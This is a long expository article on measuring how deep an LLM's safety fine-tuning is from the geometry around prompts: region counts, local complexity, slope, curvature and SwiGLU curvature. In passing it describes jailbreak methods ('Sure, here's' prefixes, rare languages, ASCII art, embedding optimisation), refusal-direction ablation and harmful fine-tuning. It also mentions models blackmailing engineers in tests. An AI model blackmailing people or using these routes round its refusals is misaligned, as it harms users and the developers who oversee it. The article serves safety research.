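# Measuring the depth of safety fine-tuning from the density of nonlinearities around prompts

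## Linear regions, safety fine-tuning and the meanings of "shallow"

A neural network computes its output by passing the input through many simple units, and the response of most of these units bends somewhere. Nonlinearity density is the number of these bends near a given input. Researchers have used it mainly to study how complicated a trained network is and how easily a small change to an input can change the output. It may also help with safety training. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but they often learn how shallow that training was only when users find ways round the refusals. If the training changes the bends around a prompt, developers could look for that change before users find those ways.

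### Hinges and regions

The standard unit in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Plotted against a single input, the output is a hinge, flat on one side and sloping on the other.

Take a network with one input x and two such neurons:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − 3·max(0, x − 2)

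Below x = 1 both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 1 and 2 only the first is on, and the output rises with slope 2. Above 2 both are on, the slopes add to 2 − 3 = −1, and the output falls. The two hinges cut the line into three linear regions. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function, meaning one with a fixed slope and a constant term. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. The three regions have the patterns off-off, on-off and on-on.

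With two inputs, each first-layer hinge becomes a crease along a straight line, and with thousands of inputs it becomes a flat sheet with one dimension fewer than the input space. Earlier layers bend the signal that later neurons receive, so the later neurons' creases change direction wherever they cross an earlier one. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the result as a division of the input space into finitely many convex polytopes, each with its own activation pattern. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) treat activation patterns and linear regions as interchangeable, which is safe for almost all weight settings. They also define local complexity, a formal version of nonlinearity density averaged over a data distribution.

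Most current language models use smooth activation functions such as SiLU and GELU instead of ReLU, so they have no sharp hinges to count. The matching quantity for these models is input curvature, which is how fast the slope of the output changes as the input moves.

### What "around a prompt" means

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, an embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 20 tokens is a single point in a space of 81,920 dimensions. The neighbourhood of a prompt is the set of points close to it.

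Almost none of those points match any text, because the vocabulary is finite and the space is continuous. The model still computes an output at all of them, and the space between words has an orderly, measurable structure. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and asked Llama 3 whether the resulting fruit was red. The answer changed smoothly from yes to no. When they asked for the fruit's most common colour, the answer changed from red to green to yellow, though the blend matches no token in the vocabulary.

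It is less obvious how much that structure matters for safety. A chat user can reach only the points that correspond to text, the nearest of which is a whole token away, whereas someone with the model's weights can feed in any vector. Attackers exploit this by optimising embeddings directly. A measurement around a prompt therefore covers the inputs available to someone with the weights better than those available to a chat user.

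### Safety fine-tuning and jailbreaks

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a language model into three stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives the model its abilities. Instruction fine-tuning teaches it to follow requests. Neither stage limits which requests it follows, so developers add safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

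In the simplest method of safety fine-tuning, which is supervised, developers pair a harmful request x with a refusal y and adjust the weights to make each token of the refusal more likely given the request and the refusal tokens before it. This minimises −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) over the positions t. Preference training instead uses two responses to the same request, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, computes how much more likely the better response has become since this stage began, subtracts the same figure for the worse response, and adjusts the weights to increase the difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reaches a similar end by scoring responses that the model generates.

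A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. Jain and colleagues follow Wei and colleagues in dividing jailbreaks into two broad kinds. Some make helpfulness conflict with safety, for instance by demanding that the reply open with "Sure, here's". Others put the request in a form that the safety data didn't cover, such as a less common language or ASCII art.

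### Holmes's random networks and a reader's question

The question of how training changes the density of nonlinearities came up in a discussion of untrained networks. In *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, Holmes (2023) wanted to explain why neural networks favour simple functions. Earlier work had measured a function's simplicity by its description length. Holmes pointed out that a regular sawtooth wave has a very short description but is hard for a ReLU network to fit, and proposed a geometric measure in which a function is simple if it has few kinks or if its kinks are close together.

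The paper covers the simplest interesting case, a network with one input, one hidden layer of w ReLU neurons, random weights and no training data. Such a network has at most w kinks. A neuron with weight a and bias b has its kink at x = −b/a, which is between −1 and 1 exactly when the bias is smaller in magnitude than the weight. If both are drawn from the same uniform interval, this happens half the time, so the expected number of kinks between −1 and 1 is w/2. Normal distributions of equal variance give the same result.

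Holmes then drew the biases as before but took the whole list of weights from a ball in w dimensions. Each coordinate is small in a high-dimensional ball, so most biases are larger in magnitude than their weights and most hinges land far away. The expected count drops to about √(2w/π), which for a thousand neurons is roughly 25 kinks, compared with 500 in the first case. Doubling the range of both weights and biases doesn't change the count, because −b/a stays the same.

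Holmes also wrote this up on the forum LessWrong, under the title "Neural networks biased towards geometrically simple functions?". A reader there questioned whether the density of nonlinearities would reveal anything interesting about training if training a large network moves its weights only a short distance, a premise the reader marked as needing a citation. Holmes, posting as DavidHolmes, answered "I hope so!" and asked in which norm the movements were small. The reader also suspected that LayerNorm, a step that rescales the signal inside a language model, increases the density of nonlinearities. Holmes promised to look into it.

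A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and different norms give different results for fine-tuning. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared seven released models with their base models. Measured by the root of the summed squares, the total change was 1% to 13% of the size of the weights. In OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developers publish every stage, the supervised stage changed the weights by 9.8%, while the DPO and reinforcement learning stages each changed them by less than 0.5%.

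Another rule is to count the weights that changed at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning and DPO changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. Rounding may explain why some of the others stayed unchanged. Altaf's first runs stored weights in a 16-bit format that discards very small updates, and for that reason alone 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

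The reader's premise holds by most of these rules, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. When Altaf added random noise of the same size as the real update to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%. Holmes's formula shows how changes of the same size could also have very different effects on the kinks. A neuron with weight 0.01 and bias −0.02 has its hinge at x = 2, and adding 0.01 to the weight moves it to x = 1. A neuron with weight 10 and bias −20 has its hinge in the same place, but moving it as far takes a change a thousand times larger.

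Theory allows either outcome. Patel and Montúfar distinguish "lazy" training, in which a network behaves almost like its own linear approximation and its regions hardly change, from a more active regime in which the regions move a lot. Which regime better describes a language model's safety fine-tuning has to be measured, and the size of the weight change is not enough to determine it.

### Three meanings of shallow, two of fragile

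Papers on safety training use "shallow" in at least three ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) uses depth to mean position in the response. Safety training is shallow in this sense if it changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, enough to start a refusal. If such a model is forced past those tokens, it tends to continue much as it would have without safety training. The paper calls alignment "deep" if the model can recover from a harmful start.

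Others use "shallow" to mean that refusal depends on very little inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that deleting one direction from a model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, disables refusal. It also reports that adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. The exact number of directions is disputed, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

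The third meaning of "shallow" is narrow coverage. Safety datasets are much smaller and less varied than pretraining data and, as Jain and colleagues note, mostly in English, so a model can refuse a request in one form and comply with it in another. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a recent case from Anthropic, whose earlier tests had shown models blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail in the test but did not change misbehaviour on separate audits.

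These three kinds of shallowness can occur separately. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) more or less treats them as one problem, listing the first few tokens, a small set of neurons, the single direction and the ease of undoing alignment with ten examples as evidence that alignment is "fundamentally shallow". But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses harmful content far into the response, which doesn't show how many directions are involved. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) even treats the small number of directions as an advantage, since a small, targeted change to the weights might then make a model safe with less harm to its reasoning. A model could also refuse harmful requests in forty languages and still comply when its response is forced to begin with "Sure".

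The superficial alignment hypothesis is the related idea that post-training as a whole mostly changes a model's style. It is a much broader claim than any of the three. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds some evidence compatible with a version of the hypothesis, but none establishing that only style changes.

Safety fine-tuning can be "fragile" in two senses. A jailbreak can defeat it by changing the input while the weights stay fixed, and further training can change the weights so that the model gives harmful answers even to plain requests. In an example of further training from Qi and colleagues, six steps on a hundred harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Developers who offer customers fine-tuning have to worry about both.

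The distinction matters for a geometric measurement. Nonlinearity density and input curvature describe what happens when the input changes, so they bear directly on jailbreaks, at least those that stay near the original prompt, which a role-play script of several hundred words does not. For further training, the natural quantity is parameter curvature, which describes how a loss bends as the weights change. Input geometry could still be informative there, for example if a boundary between refusing and complying lies so close to a prompt that a slight change in the weights moves the boundary past it. But connecting input geometry to further training takes an extra step of argument, which could fail.

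### The hypothesis in testable form

The idea that geometry reveals shallow training contains three claims, each of which could be true without the next:

1. Safety fine-tuning changes the nonlinearity density or input curvature around prompts, and changes it more than an equal amount of training on ordinary text would.
2. The change tracks the depth of the training, where somebody has measured depth separately, by tokens, directions or coverage.
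3. The geometric measurement predicts which models will fail, under jailbreaks or under further training, better than cheaper measurements do.

The first claim includes a comparison with ordinary text because any training changes a network somehow. Altaf measured how concentrated weight updates are in a few directions and found that, on one model, instruction data gave almost the same figure as Wikipedia or computer code. DPO gave the same shape of update even when half of its preference labels were swapped. Input geometry might be more discriminating than these weight measurements, but a before-and-after difference alone would prove very little.

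To test the second claim, a researcher has to say in advance which way the change should go, because a study that accepted either result as confirmation could not show the claim to be false. Deep training might smooth the area around a harmful prompt, so that refusal holds over a wide neighbourhood. It might instead add bends there, because the model now has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The answer may also differ among the three kinds of depth.

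The third claim would be the most useful to a developer and is probably the hardest to establish. Counting refusals on a list of harmful prompts takes little compute, and so does measuring the refusal margin, which is the score of refusing minus the score of complying at a given point in the response. Curvature in a space of tens of thousands of dimensions takes far more compute to estimate, so it is worth estimating only if it predicts failures that the simpler measures miss.

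## Choosing between region density, slope and curvature

To test whether safety fine-tuning changes the geometry around a prompt, a researcher has to choose among at least five quantities from the literature. On the same network, one quantity can rise while another falls, mainly because some treat all bends alike while others give more weight to sharp ones. One quantity also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling does not change the output.

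### Counting regions along a line

The most direct approach is to count the affine pieces of the output along a straight line from one input to another. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the line as γ(s) = x₀ + s·v, with s running from 0 to 1. Their region count α(f; γ) is the smallest number of intervals the line can be divided into so that f(γ(s)) is affine on each. The earlier example network with hinges at 1 and 2 has a count of 3 on the line from x = 0 to x = 3.

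In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) counted how often neurons switch state as the input follows a path. During training, the count fell when the network started from large random weights, which made the output unstable, and rose when it started from small ones. A rise or fall in this count after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the starting model as much as the new training.

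The architecture gives only a loose upper bound on the count. Qi, Wei and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)···(n_L + 1) pieces on any line. For three layers of 64 neurons, the bound is 274,625. Their trained networks had far fewer pieces than such bounds allow. They also trained three-layer networks to reproduce curves with a known number of pieces. A four-piece curve needs at least two neurons according to the formula, but the smallest network that succeeded had 108.

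Older counting methods checked the activation pattern at evenly spaced points, so they could miss any region narrower than the spacing. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, instead jump from boundary to boundary. From a point x, moving in direction d, a neuron with weights w and bias b switches after a distance of

λ = −(w·x + b) / (w·d)

For a neuron in a deeper layer, x and d are the point and the direction when they reach that layer. The algorithm computes λ for every neuron, takes the nearest crossing ahead, steps just past it, updates the activation pattern and repeats. Each region requires one pass through the network, and the search finds every region wider than a set tolerance, which was one millionth in the experiments.

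### Large bends, small bends and absolute deviation

Even an accurate count of regions ignores the size of the bends between them. Suppose network A's output is flat from x = 0 to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 4 until x = 1. Network B's output has eight evenly spaced bends between x = 0 and x = 1, and its slope alternates between 0 and 0.01. B has nine regions and A has two, but a plot of B would look like a straight line.

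Gamba and colleagues propose absolute deviation to deal with this. They draw the straight chord a(x) that joins the output at the two ends of the line, and measure the area between the chord and the output:

absolute deviation = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

For network A, the chord rises from 0 to 2. The gap is widest at the midpoint, where it is 1, so the area is 0.5. For network B, the area is about 0.0002. For a network with several outputs, the combined measure is the square root of the sum of the squared areas, one for each output.

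For a single bend, the area is s·p·q/2, where s is the change in slope and p and q are the distances from the bend to the two ends. Doubling both distances quadruples the area, so only lines of equal length are comparable. A bend near an endpoint also adds little area. If network A's bend moved from 0.5 to 0.05, its absolute deviation would drop from 0.5 to 0.095, though the bend would be just as sharp. A line used to study the surroundings of a prompt should therefore have the prompt at its midpoint.

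Gamba and colleagues compared the two measures on image classifiers, an eight-layer VGG and a ResNet18, trained mostly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They followed 1,024 closed paths, each running from a training image through slightly shifted copies of it and back. In one experiment they trained ResNet18s of increasing width on data with 20% wrong labels. Test error showed double descent, rising to a peak at the width where the network was just large enough to memorise every label, then falling as the networks grew. Absolute deviation peaked at the same width and fell with the test error, while region density rose steadily with model size throughout.

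Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size, so another of their experiments is more relevant here. They kept the architecture fixed and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, which forces the network to learn a more contorted function. Absolute deviation was higher than with clean labels on at least 99% of the paths in both architectures. Region density was higher on 78% to 100% of the paths in the ResNet18 but on almost none in the VGG. Across all the training settings, the rank correlation between density and deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27.

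Safety fine-tuning also changes the training data while the architecture stays fixed. If the same change of data can raise region density in one image classifier and lower it in another, then a fall in region density in one family of language models is weak evidence that it will fall in another.

### Local complexity

A line passes through only a sliver of the space around a prompt. Patel and Montúfar wanted a density at each point. In a fixed network a point either lies on a boundary or doesn't, so its density would be infinite or zero. They get round this by adding random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every bias. The noise shifts the boundaries about, and the density is an average over the shifts:

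f(x) = lim (ε→0) E[area of boundary within ε of x] / (volume within ε of x)

In one dimension the "area" is just the number of kinks. Local complexity, or LC, is the average of f(x) over the data distribution. Their Theorem 2 turns this definition into something a computer can evaluate:

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1ᵢ(x) ]

The sum runs over all neurons. zᵢ(x) is the neuron's weighted input before the threshold, and ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ is how fast it changes as the network's input moves. ρᵢ is the density of the noisy threshold, a bell curve centred on the neuron's actual threshold. The last factor is 1 if a chain of active neurons connects the neuron to the output, and 0 otherwise. Patel and Montúfar drop this factor in their estimates. Dropping it can only raise the estimate, and rarely matters in fully connected networks of reasonable width. The sum is large when many neurons are close to their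 thresholds and respond strongly to changes in the input.

The neuron max(0, 2x − 1) illustrates the formula. It has weight 2 and threshold 1, so with σ = 0.5 its density is 2·ρ(2x). At x = 0.5 the neuron is on its boundary, where ρ is 0.798 and the density is 1.60. At x = 1 the weighted input is 2, which is two standard deviations above the threshold, so ρ is 0.108 and the density is 0.22. The density integrates to 1 over the whole line because there is one kink, which the noise blurs over a width of about σ/2, or 0.25.

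### The rescaling problem

If we double the neuron's weight and threshold, and halve the weight that the next layer applies to its output, the result is ½·max(0, 4x − 2). This equals max(0, 2x − 1) for every x, so the kink has not moved. But with σ still at 0.5, the density is now 3.19 on the boundary and about 0.001 at x = 1. Someone who measured only at x = 1 would report that nonlinearity had fallen 200-fold, although the function is unchanged.

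The density still adds up to 1 along the line, but the same noise is now smaller relative to the weighted input, so it blurs the kink over half the width. Averaging over widely spread data would hide much of this effect, but the full effect appears in a measurement around one prompt. Region counts, absolute deviation, slope and curvature don't have this problem because they depend only on the function the network computes.

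Ordinary training changes the scale of weights. Patel and Montúfar found that networks trained with stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights, tended to have lower local complexity. At fixed noise, smaller weights can lower measured local complexity even if the regions stay where they are, so part of that difference may come from weight scale alone.

The remedy is to scale the noise to the pre-activations, the weighted inputs that each neuron receives. In the example, doubling σ to 1 along with the weight and threshold brings the readings back to 1.60 and 0.22. Batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's pre-activation over a batch of training examples, has a similar effect on the boundaries. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* that it places each boundary at a standardised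 offset from the centre of the batch, multiplied by the batch's spread, so the raw bias has no effect on the boundary's position.

To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a researcher can run both versions on the same reference prompts, record the standard deviation of every neuron's pre-activation in each version, and set the noise to the same fraction of that version's own standard deviations. Using the base model's standard deviations for both would bring the problem back.

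The size of a neuron's pre-activation is a proxy that takes less compute, but it also changes under rescaling. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) links this size to whether the neuron's boundary cuts the neighbourhood of a data point. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and threshold β, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x − β| / ‖w‖. In the example, rescaling doubles |w·x − β| at x = 1 from 1 to 2, but the distance stays at 0.5.

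The noise level also sets the resolution, since more noise blurs neighbouring boundaries together. Patel and Montúfar mapped one small network at three noise levels, from 0.025 to 0.1. A study of language models should also use several levels, because a difference that appears at only one is weak evidence.

### Local slope and its link to local complexity

Local slope is ‖∇g(x)‖, the norm of the gradient of a chosen output g with respect to the input. For safety training, the natural choice of g is the refusal margin m. If the margin were exactly linear around a prompt, the shortest step that reduced it to zero would have length m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖. This ratio is more useful than the slope alone because doubling all of a model's scores would double both the margin and the slope without changing the ratio or which response scores highest.

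Slope describes a single point, so it can be zero at a prompt even when a steep region is right beside it. In the earlier example with hinges at 1 and 2, the slope is zero at x = 0.99 and 2 just past x = 1.

Patel and Montúfar connect slope to local complexity through a quantity they call total variation, or TV, which is the average local slope over the data, with the same noise on the biases. For a network with L layers they prove that

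TV · L·c / max C_l − (two correction terms) ≤ LC

Here C_l is the most that the layers after layer l can amplify a change in their input, and c is a constant that depends on the noise. One correction term accounts for neurons with no active path to the output, and the other for cutting off the tails of the noise distribution. The inequality limits the average slope when local complexity is low, but the limit is higher if the later layers amplify strongly. It sets no lower bound on the slope, so a network can have many bends near the data and still be nearly flat there, as network B is.

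For a network with a single input, they also prove a guarantee against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change the network's answer. Suppose the margin at a point is above γ and the data density is at least c₀ everywhere within a distance ε. If TV is at most c₀·γ, no adversarial example exists within ε, because the margin can fall by at most γ over that distance and so stays above zero. The argument doesn't extend to a prompt with tens of thousands of dimensions, where the margin could be steep along a few directions that barely affect the average.

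Patel and Montúfar's experiments only partly support the link between local complexity and total variation. They trained a four-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity and total variation fell together while accuracy on adversarial images rose. When training started from weights of the usual size, adversarial accuracy still rose as local complexity fell, but total variation sometimes rose too. Patel and Montúfar attribute this to growing amplification in the later layers, which is consistent with the inequality. Local complexity is therefore not a reliable substitute for slope, and researchers who need the slope should measure it directly.

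### Input curvature

For a smooth output g, the input curvature at x in a unit direction v is vᵀ∇²g(x)v, where ∇²g is the matrix of second derivatives. Curvature over all directions is often summarized by the matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

In a ReLU network, curvature is zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries. In a smooth network, each bend is spread over some width. Along a line, the curvature across a bend adds up to the total change in slope, so sharp bends count for more than slight ones, whereas region density counts all bends equally. Measured this way, network A's single bend totals 4, and network B's eight bends together total 0.08.

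Curvature at one point can still fail to reveal a sharp bend nearby. For example, two smoothed hinges can both have a slope change of 4, with most of the change occurring over a width of about 0.4 in the gentle hinge and about 0.04 in the sharp one. At a distance of 0.1 from the centre of the bend, the curvature is about 7.9 for the gentle hinge but only about 0.02 for the sharp one.

A finite step solves this. Choose a distance h and compute

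[g(x + hv) − 2g(x) + g(x − hv)] / h²

With h = 0.2, the same two hinges give 7.4 and 10.0, so the sharp bend now has the higher value. The formula needs only three model evaluations per direction and works for both ReLU and smooth networks. Its result depends on h, so a researcher should choose h beforehand and then vary it as a check, as with the noise level in local complexity.

*From Alexnet to Transformers* (Bouniot, Redko and colleagues, 2023) offers another way to handle smooth activations. It scores each activation function by how far its outputs depart from a fitted affine map, divided by a measure of the outputs' spread. The division removes the effect of the weights' scale, but the score describes a whole dataset rather than the surroundings of one prompt.

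### Falling density can mean robustness or failure

Much of the interest in region density comes from *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, in which Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked it through very long training runs. Around each data point, they choose 25 random perpendicular directions and take the points at distance r on either side along each one. They pass these 50 points through the network and count, layer by layer, the neurons that are on for some points and off for others. They also call their measure local complexity, but it counts nearby boundaries without adding noise, so rescaling the weights doesn't affect it. The radius must be small because later layers distort the neighbourhood. In one CIFAR-10 network, the distortion stayed low up to r = 0.014, and most of their experiments used 0.005.

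In most of the networks, the count fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the last fall began after roughly 10,000 steps, about when the network started to withstand adversarial images. Exact maps of two-dimensional slices showed that the boundaries had moved away from the training data and gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In a small 12-layer GPT model trained on Shakespeare's text, the count similarly fell while resistance to small changes in the model's embeddings rose.

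If safety fine-tuning works in the same way, whether the density of nonlinearities rises or falls should depend on the prompt. It would fall around a plainly harmful request, which is far from the boundary between refusing and complying, and rise around a borderline one. The average change over both could be near zero even if the regions had moved a lot.

The late fall came long after these networks had fitted their data, however, and safety fine-tuning is usually short, so it could end while density is still rising. The pattern also depends on the architecture. With batch normalisation, the count stayed higher and the late gain in robustness disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the count kept rising. Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of why the boundaries move so late.

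Few regions can also be a sign that training has failed. Qi, Wei and colleagues, in *Expressivity Saturation*, gave a small network, with three layers of 32 neurons, random points in a square with random labels, and then enumerated every region in the square. The untrained network had about 1,150 regions. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had the following numbers:

| Training points | Regions in the square |
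|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 68 |

Adding randomly labelled points made the task harder, but the region count rose only at first and then collapsed. The low count at 10,000 points reflected the network's failure to form any useful decision boundary, not an elegant solution. The count also depended on the optimiser, since with 5,000 points a plainer one left 962 regions and the standard one left 452. Random labels are an extreme case, and exact enumeration is feasible only for small networks with a few inputs, so these numbers don't carry over to language models.

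Still, low density was associated with robustness in Humayun and colleagues' networks but with failure in these. A safety-tuned model that refused every request, including harmless ones, might also show low density around harmful prompts. Density measurements therefore need to be paired with behavioural tests on both harmful and harmless requests.

### Which quantity suits which question

| Question | Quantity | What to hold fixed |
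|---|---|---|
| How many affine pieces lie between two inputs? | Region count along a line | The endpoints |
| How crowded are the boundaries around this prompt, whatever their size? | Local complexity, or a count of neurons that switch nearby | Noise relative to each neuron's spread, or the radius |
| How small a step might undo a refusal, judging from the prompt itself? | Refusal margin divided by its local slope | The unit of input distance |
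| Does that slope hold a little further out? | Input curvature over a finite step | The step length, and the scale of the output |
| How far does the output between two inputs depart from a straight line? | Absolute deviation | The length of the line, and the scale of the output |

Region density and local complexity cover the whole network, including the many neurons that have little to do with refusal, so they are suitable for testing whether fine-tuning changed the model near a prompt at all. Slope, curvature and absolute deviation can all be measured on the refusal margin, so they are better for testing whether a refusal will survive a change in the input. The ratio of margin to slope is the natural first measure for predicting jailbreaks, with finite-step curvature as a check on how far to trust it.

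## Taking the measurement on a language model

Region counts and local complexity suit piecewise linear networks, but modern language models are not piecewise linear. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) describes the design of Meta's Llama models, which strongly influenced the Qwen and Mistral families. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. A normalisation step comes before each block, and the block adds its output to the vector as it was before normalisation. Attention, normalisation and the feed-forward block each compute a different kind of curved function.

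### Attention and normalisation

For each token, an attention head scores that token and the ones before it. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. With two tokens, the weight on one of them is σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is its score minus the other token's. As Δ goes from −5 to 5, the weight rises from 0.007 to 0.993 without a kink.

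In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) let the softmax temperature fall to zero, so that each head copies only the highest-scoring token and the regions can be counted. They prove that the largest possible number of regions then grows as N^(L·min(H, d−1)), for N tokens, L layers, H heads and vectors of d numbers. At ordinary temperatures, smooth attention is exponentially close to this hard version except near a tie between tokens, so most of a head's nonlinearity is near ties. But the count is a maximum for an idealised model, not a measurement of a real model at a real prompt. Su and Liu also hold fixed the keys, the vectors that a token's query is compared with. When a whole prompt moves, queries and keys move together, and their product is quadratic even before the softmax.

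Llama's normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d. This bends a straight line of inputs into an arc on a sphere, even if no neuron switches on or off.

### SiLU as a soft hinge

The SiLU function is g·σ(g). It is close to 0 for very negative g and close to g for very positive g, like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its second derivative is

SiLU″(g) = σ(g)·(1 − σ(g))·[2 + g·(1 − 2σ(g))]

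The second derivative of SiLU is symmetric about g = 0. It is 0.5 at g = 0, 0.30 at 1 and 0.05 at 2, crosses zero near 2.4, dips no lower than −0.04 and then returns toward zero. Its integral over the whole line is 1, the same as the change in slope at a ReLU's hinge.

A researcher can therefore replace the count of nearby hinges with a soft count, in which each neuron contributes SiLU″(g) at its current input. Unlike local complexity, the soft count does not require choosing a noise level, because the hinge has a built-in width of about 2.4 on either side. Doubling the weights inside a SiLU changes the function, so rescaling cannot shrink the hinge without changing the output.

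### Gated layers are close to quadratic

The soft count would be enough if Llama's feed-forward block applied SiLU and stopped there. Instead, the block computes two linear maps of its input, the gate and the up-projection, applies SiLU to the gate, and multiplies the two together. This design is called SwiGLU. For a single input x and a single neuron, write the gate as g = Gx + a, the up-projection as u = Ux + b, and the output weight as D. The neuron contributes

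n(x) = D·SiLU(Gx + a)·(Ux + b)

When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is almost g, and the product expands to

D·[GU·x² + (Gb + Ua)·x + ab]

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, derives this expansion for a ReLU gate, where it is exact, and concludes that gated layers are piecewise quadratic. With SiLU, the second derivative is

n″(x) = D·[G²·SiLU″(g)·u + 2GU·SiLU′(g)]

The first term is the soft hinge, multiplied by the up-projection, and it fades as the gate opens. The second doesn't fade, because SiLU′ approaches 1, so the curvature settles at 2DGU. With G = U = D = 1 and a = b = 0, the values are:

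| x | Curvature of SiLU(x) | Curvature of x·SiLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| −2 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2.28 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

So a soft count based on gates would assign zero to the neuron at x = 10, even though its output bends there as much as it does almost anywhere.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which TinyLlama-1.1B is fine-tuned while the gate's activation function is gradually straightened into a line. A fully straightened layer has no hard or soft boundaries, but it is still curved because it multiplies the outputs of two linear maps.

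Queiruga tested the quadratic account by fitting a smooth one-dimensional curve with 1 to 50 neurons. The error fell roughly as the inverse cube of the number of neurons when they were gated (an exponent of −3.08) and as the inverse square when they were ordinary ReLU neurons (−2.13), which matches the theory for quadratic and linear pieces. The two types did equally well on a dataset of California house prices.

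There is evidence of open gates in real language models too. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that certain feed-forward blocks act almost exactly as quadratic forms on a few "spike" tokens, whose activations are orders of magnitude larger than usual. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the gate's response to large positive inputs makes trained SwiGLU models worse. Neither result shows what share of neurons are wide open on an ordinary token. That share would determine how far a gate-based count is from the real curvature.

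### Cones, hulls and the claim of exactness

*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) nevertheless describes these layers as piecewise affine. It is the best-known attempt to apply region geometry to Llama-type models.

Balestriero and colleagues begin with attention. Because softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, a head's output for a token must lie in the convex hull of the value vectors it averages. With three tokens, the hull is a triangle. The block adds its heads' outputs together, so its output lies in the Minkowski sum of the hulls, which is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each hull. The sum of two triangles can be a hexagon. The dimension of this set is at most the total number of non-zero attention weights across the heads, and they also connect it to failed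 refusals.

The feed-forward block then divides this space into cones. Llama's gates have no biases, so the boundary of neuron k is the hyperplane wₖ·x = 0, and all of these boundaries pass through the origin. Multiplying x by a positive number keeps it in the same cone, so RMSNorm leaves every gate's sign unchanged. The number of cones that the attention output can reach may grow exponentially with its dimension, though this is an upper bound.

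Finally, they write the block's output in each cone ω as an affine map, A_ω·x + b_ω, and call this "an exact formulation of the MLP as used in LLMs" (the MLP is the feed-forward block). Their justification comes from Balestriero and Baraniuk's *From Hard to Soft* (2018). A ReLU outputs the larger of two affine maps, 0 and g. If it instead averages them, weighted by their probabilities 1 − σ(g) and σ(g), the output is σ(g)·g, which is SiLU.

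That derivation is correct, but it doesn't make the layer affine inside a cone. The mixing weights change with x, and the derivation covers only one linear map, whereas SwiGLU multiplies two. This is easy to test, because an affine function's value at a midpoint equals the average of its values at the ends. In the example above, the gate is open at x = 1, 3 and 5. For plain SiLU, the value at 3 is 2.86 and the average of the ends is 2.85, so the affine description is a good approximation. For x·SiLU(x), the value at 3 is 8.57 and the average is 12.78, so it is a poor one.

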